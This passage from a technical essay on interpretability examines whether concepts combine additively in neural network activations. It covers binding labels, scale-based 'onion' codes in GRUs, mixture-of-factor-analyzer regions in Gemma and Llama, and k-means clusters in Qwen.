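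This experiment comes closer than most to testing addition in the residual stream. One difference vector, averaged over many names or countries, changes the binding for new names or countries without disturbing their identity. But the experiment tests behaviour, so it does not show that the interaction term between country and label is small, because later layers might ignore a large one.

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identifies a direction that encodes the order in which a text mentions things. Moving an activation along this direction makes the model assign a different attribute to an entity. The labels may therefore partly encode order, such as "first pair" and "second pair", rather than being arbitrary marks.

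Labels don't remove the limit on a single vector. If red and square carry label b₁, and blue and circle carry b₂, all four tokens add up to

red + blue + square + circle + 2b₁ + 2b₂

The other scene gives the same total. The labels preserve the binding only while the tokens stay separate, and using them requires comparing tokens. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that attention heads do this, which is plausible because attention multiplies one token's vector by another's. Concepts can therefore add within each token's vector, even though a sum over all the tokens would lose the binding. Any layer that summarises the whole scene in one vector must preserve the binding another way, such as by storing the properties of different objects in different subspaces.

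### Storing a sequence by scale

A network can also distinguish the parts of a sum by their size. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols. A GRU reads one symbol at a time and must store the whole sequence in a single vector, its hidden state. Networks with hidden states of 48 to 1,024 dimensions all reached at least 95% accuracy.

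The smallest networks used what Csordás and colleagues call an onion representation. Each symbol has one direction, whatever its position, and the position determines how long its vector is. For example, the sequence a, b, c might become

h = e_a + 0.1e_b + 0.01e_c

where e_a is the vector for symbol a. This resembles a decimal number, in which the same digit can stand for hundreds, tens or units. The largest term dominates, so the network outputs a. It then receives a as its next input and removes e_a from the hidden state, which leaves b as the largest term.

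The researchers tested three accounts by trying to change one or more stored symbols. The first row of the table assumes that each position has its own subspace, and the second that each pair of neighbouring symbols has one. For the third, they learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position, then added the scaled difference between the new and old symbols. The figures are the percentage of interventions that produced exactly the intended sequence:

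| Stored as | 48 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| One subspace per pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Scale for each position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

In the two smallest networks, only the scale intervention works. With 64 dimensions, a control with fixed values for the parameters that let the scale shrink or grow with position reached only 21%. Probes, including nonlinear ones, failed to read the whole sequence at once from the hidden state of these networks, but a probe that removed one symbol at a time succeeded. The scale intervention also works on the large networks, even though they have separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues think this is because all the networks gradually close their gates as they read, and suitable scales can imitate this pattern. The intervention's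 success is therefore not enough to show that a network uses an onion representation.

Csordás and colleagues present the small networks as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis. The networks are a counterexample to the idea that each concept has its own direction, since "b in second place" and "b in third place" share one. They also violate Olah's condition that a longer vector means a stronger feature, because length here encodes position. But the hidden state, as the researchers describe it, is still a sum. Changing the symbol in one position adds the same vector whatever the other symbols are, so the interaction term between two positions is zero. Concepts therefore still add if they are defined as "b in second place" and so on, although no linear readout can recover them all. This is also a form of matrix binding in which A and B differ mainly in scale, so the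 copies of a symbol are not perpendicular.

It is unclear how far this carries over to transformers, which Csordás and colleagues did not test. They suspect that similar codes can arise there because large language models store an enormous number of features in a relatively small residual stream. The small GRUs similarly had to fit roughly 300 combinations of symbol and position into 64 dimensions or fewer.

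Transformers are less likely to learn such codes because they can read earlier tokens through attention, so they have less need to compress a sequence into one vector. Decoding by scale is also sequential. The GRU is helped by seeing each symbol it has just produced, whereas a transformer would have to decode one scale at a time within its stack of layers. Normalisation would not prevent such codes, because rescaling the whole vector leaves the ratios between its parts nearly unchanged. Low numerical precision would not necessarily prevent them either, because the GRUs learned them even with 16-bit numbers.

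### Regions with their own directions

A single set of directions for the whole space is also an assumption. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, replace it with many regions, each with directions of its own. Shafran and Geva had earlier proposed the factorization of MLP neurons, but this method works on the residual stream. It uses a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s, which assumes that each activation comes from one of K regions:

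x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

The vector μₖ is the centre of region k. The columns of Wₖ are the main directions in which activations vary around that centre, z gives the distance to move along each, and ε is noise. Each region is therefore a cloud of points, long in a few directions and thin in the rest. Training adjusts the centres and directions to make the observed activations as probable as possible. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that an activation belongs to each region.

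The researchers used 100 million activations from each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions with ten directions each. One region in Llama covers film and book genres, and its centre promotes words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". One of its directions leads towards fantasy and another towards television. A narrower region contains uses of the word "National", with directions for sports leagues and for committees. Larger themes, such as emotions, span several neighbouring regions. Of 670 regions examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

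Activations can form separate regions and still be additive. Suppose English legal text is at (0, 0), French legal text at (0, 1), English sports text at (10, 0) and French sports text at (10, 1). The points form two distant clusters, one per topic, yet the interaction term is zero because changing English to French adds (0, 1) in both. Additivity fails if the same property moves activations differently in different regions. If French added (0, 1, 0) to legal text and (0, 0, 1) to sports text, the interaction term would be (0, 1, −1).

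Either case is possible in MFA because each region has its own Wₖ. Finding out which applies would require measuring the shift for a single property, such as French, in many regions. Comparing the columns of Wₖ won't work because, as Shafran and colleagues point out, rotating them leaves the model unchanged. Their examples show that genre and the uses of "National" vary in different ways, but these are different properties. The regions therefore cast doubt on using one global list of directions, but they don't refute concept additivity.

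### Regions compared with autoencoders

MFA describes an activation with far fewer parts than a sparse autoencoder does. Shafran and colleagues measured how much of each method's reconstruction people can interpret, dividing the total length of the parts judged interpretable by the total length of all parts. The average was 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for public sparse autoencoders.

The gap is large, but the two methods were tested differently. An autoencoder feature counted as interpretable if an existing description of it fitted the context. For MFA's local part, annotators checked whether an activation's nearest neighbours in the region shared a concept that the most distant points lacked, which is probably an easier test to pass. A region's centre also includes whatever all the layer's activations have in common, so it can account for much of the total length. Autoencoders can put this common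 part in their constant term, which the measure leaves out. The measure also ignores whatever the reconstruction fails to capture.

Another comparison asked whether each method can isolate the part of an activation that carries a particular fact. Given a city, for example, one should be able to change the continent the model associates with it and leave its language alone. The multiple-choice task tests whether one can change which option the model points to. DAS is a supervised method that searches for the best subspace:

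| Task | Gemma: SAE | Gemma: MFA | Gemma: DAS | Llama: SAE | Llama: MFA | Llama: DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Multiple choice | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the autoencoders on every task, which may be partly because the researchers fitted it to the benchmark's own training examples. When they used only the region centres in Gemma, the scores for continent, language and country hardly changed, but the multiple-choice score fell from 80% to 39%. An activation's region therefore indicates a city's continent, while the position of the right option depends on variation within a region.

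MFA also did better at steering in most settings. It roughly doubled the median score of autoencoder features on Gemma and raised it by about a third on Llama, although it did poorly in Llama's layer 8. Prompting and a supervised steering method did better still. The intervention moves an activation part of the way to a region's centre:

x ← (1 − α)x + αμ

This shrinks everything else in x as it introduces the new concept, and at α = 1 none of the original activation remains. Success shows that the centre represents something the model can express, but gives little evidence about whether the new concept combines with those already in x.

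### Clusters without local directions

An informal 2026 experiment dropped the local directions and used k-means, which assigns each activation to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. The data were nearly 25 million activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with their mean subtracted and each then scaled to length 1. The experiment divided them into 64 clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster in two until there were 2,048.

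The coherence test gave a language model two sets of 20 text snippets, one drawn from a single cluster and the other containing one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. The model identified the single-cluster set about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It succeeded about 79% of the time when the test used features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer.

The author acknowledges that the snippets for clusters were selected much more strictly than those for autoencoder features. With 64 clusters, each had about 161,000 candidates, so the 20 snippets closest to the centre were the top 0.01%. The autoencoder had 65,536 features with only about 39 candidates each, so the 20 strongest snippets were around half of a feature's candidates. Weak activations of autoencoder features are often hard to interpret, which could explain the gap in accuracy. Accuracy stayed about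 the same with 2,048 clusters, where the top 20 were still only about 0.4% of each cluster. A fair comparison would draw snippets from the same top percentage of candidates for both methods.

The test also marks the word that produced each activation, and many clusters consist mostly of one word or a few similar ones. A randomised transformer would therefore be a useful control, as it was for autoencoders. In two examples, replacing an activation with one that points towards a cluster's centre changed the text that followed. After "import java", Qwen continued as if the last word had been "org". As with MFA's steering, this replaces the old activation rather than adding a concept to it.

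K-means assigns each activation to the one region whose centre is nearest, so sharing a region depends on the whole activation. Two activations can share a feature even when they are far apart. A French legal text and a French sports text have "French" in common even if their topics put them in different regions. This matters for claim (d), that inputs with similar concepts activate similar neurons. If a region is narrow enough, continuity alone ensures that its members produce similar activations in the next MLP layer. K-means regions depend on where activations gather, however, while the polytope account defines regions by which neurons are on or off. If two texts share only a feature, how much their active neurons overlap depends on the neurons' thresholds and on everything else in the texts.

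The clusters for the word "in" include one for uses after a verb, one for uses in medical texts, and one for uses at the start of a sentence. The medical "in" cluster covers only a small part of the medical topic, because other words from medical texts belong to other clusters. If the medical topic is an additive component of Qwen's residual stream, the difference between a word's medical and ordinary uses should be the same vector for "in" as for other words.
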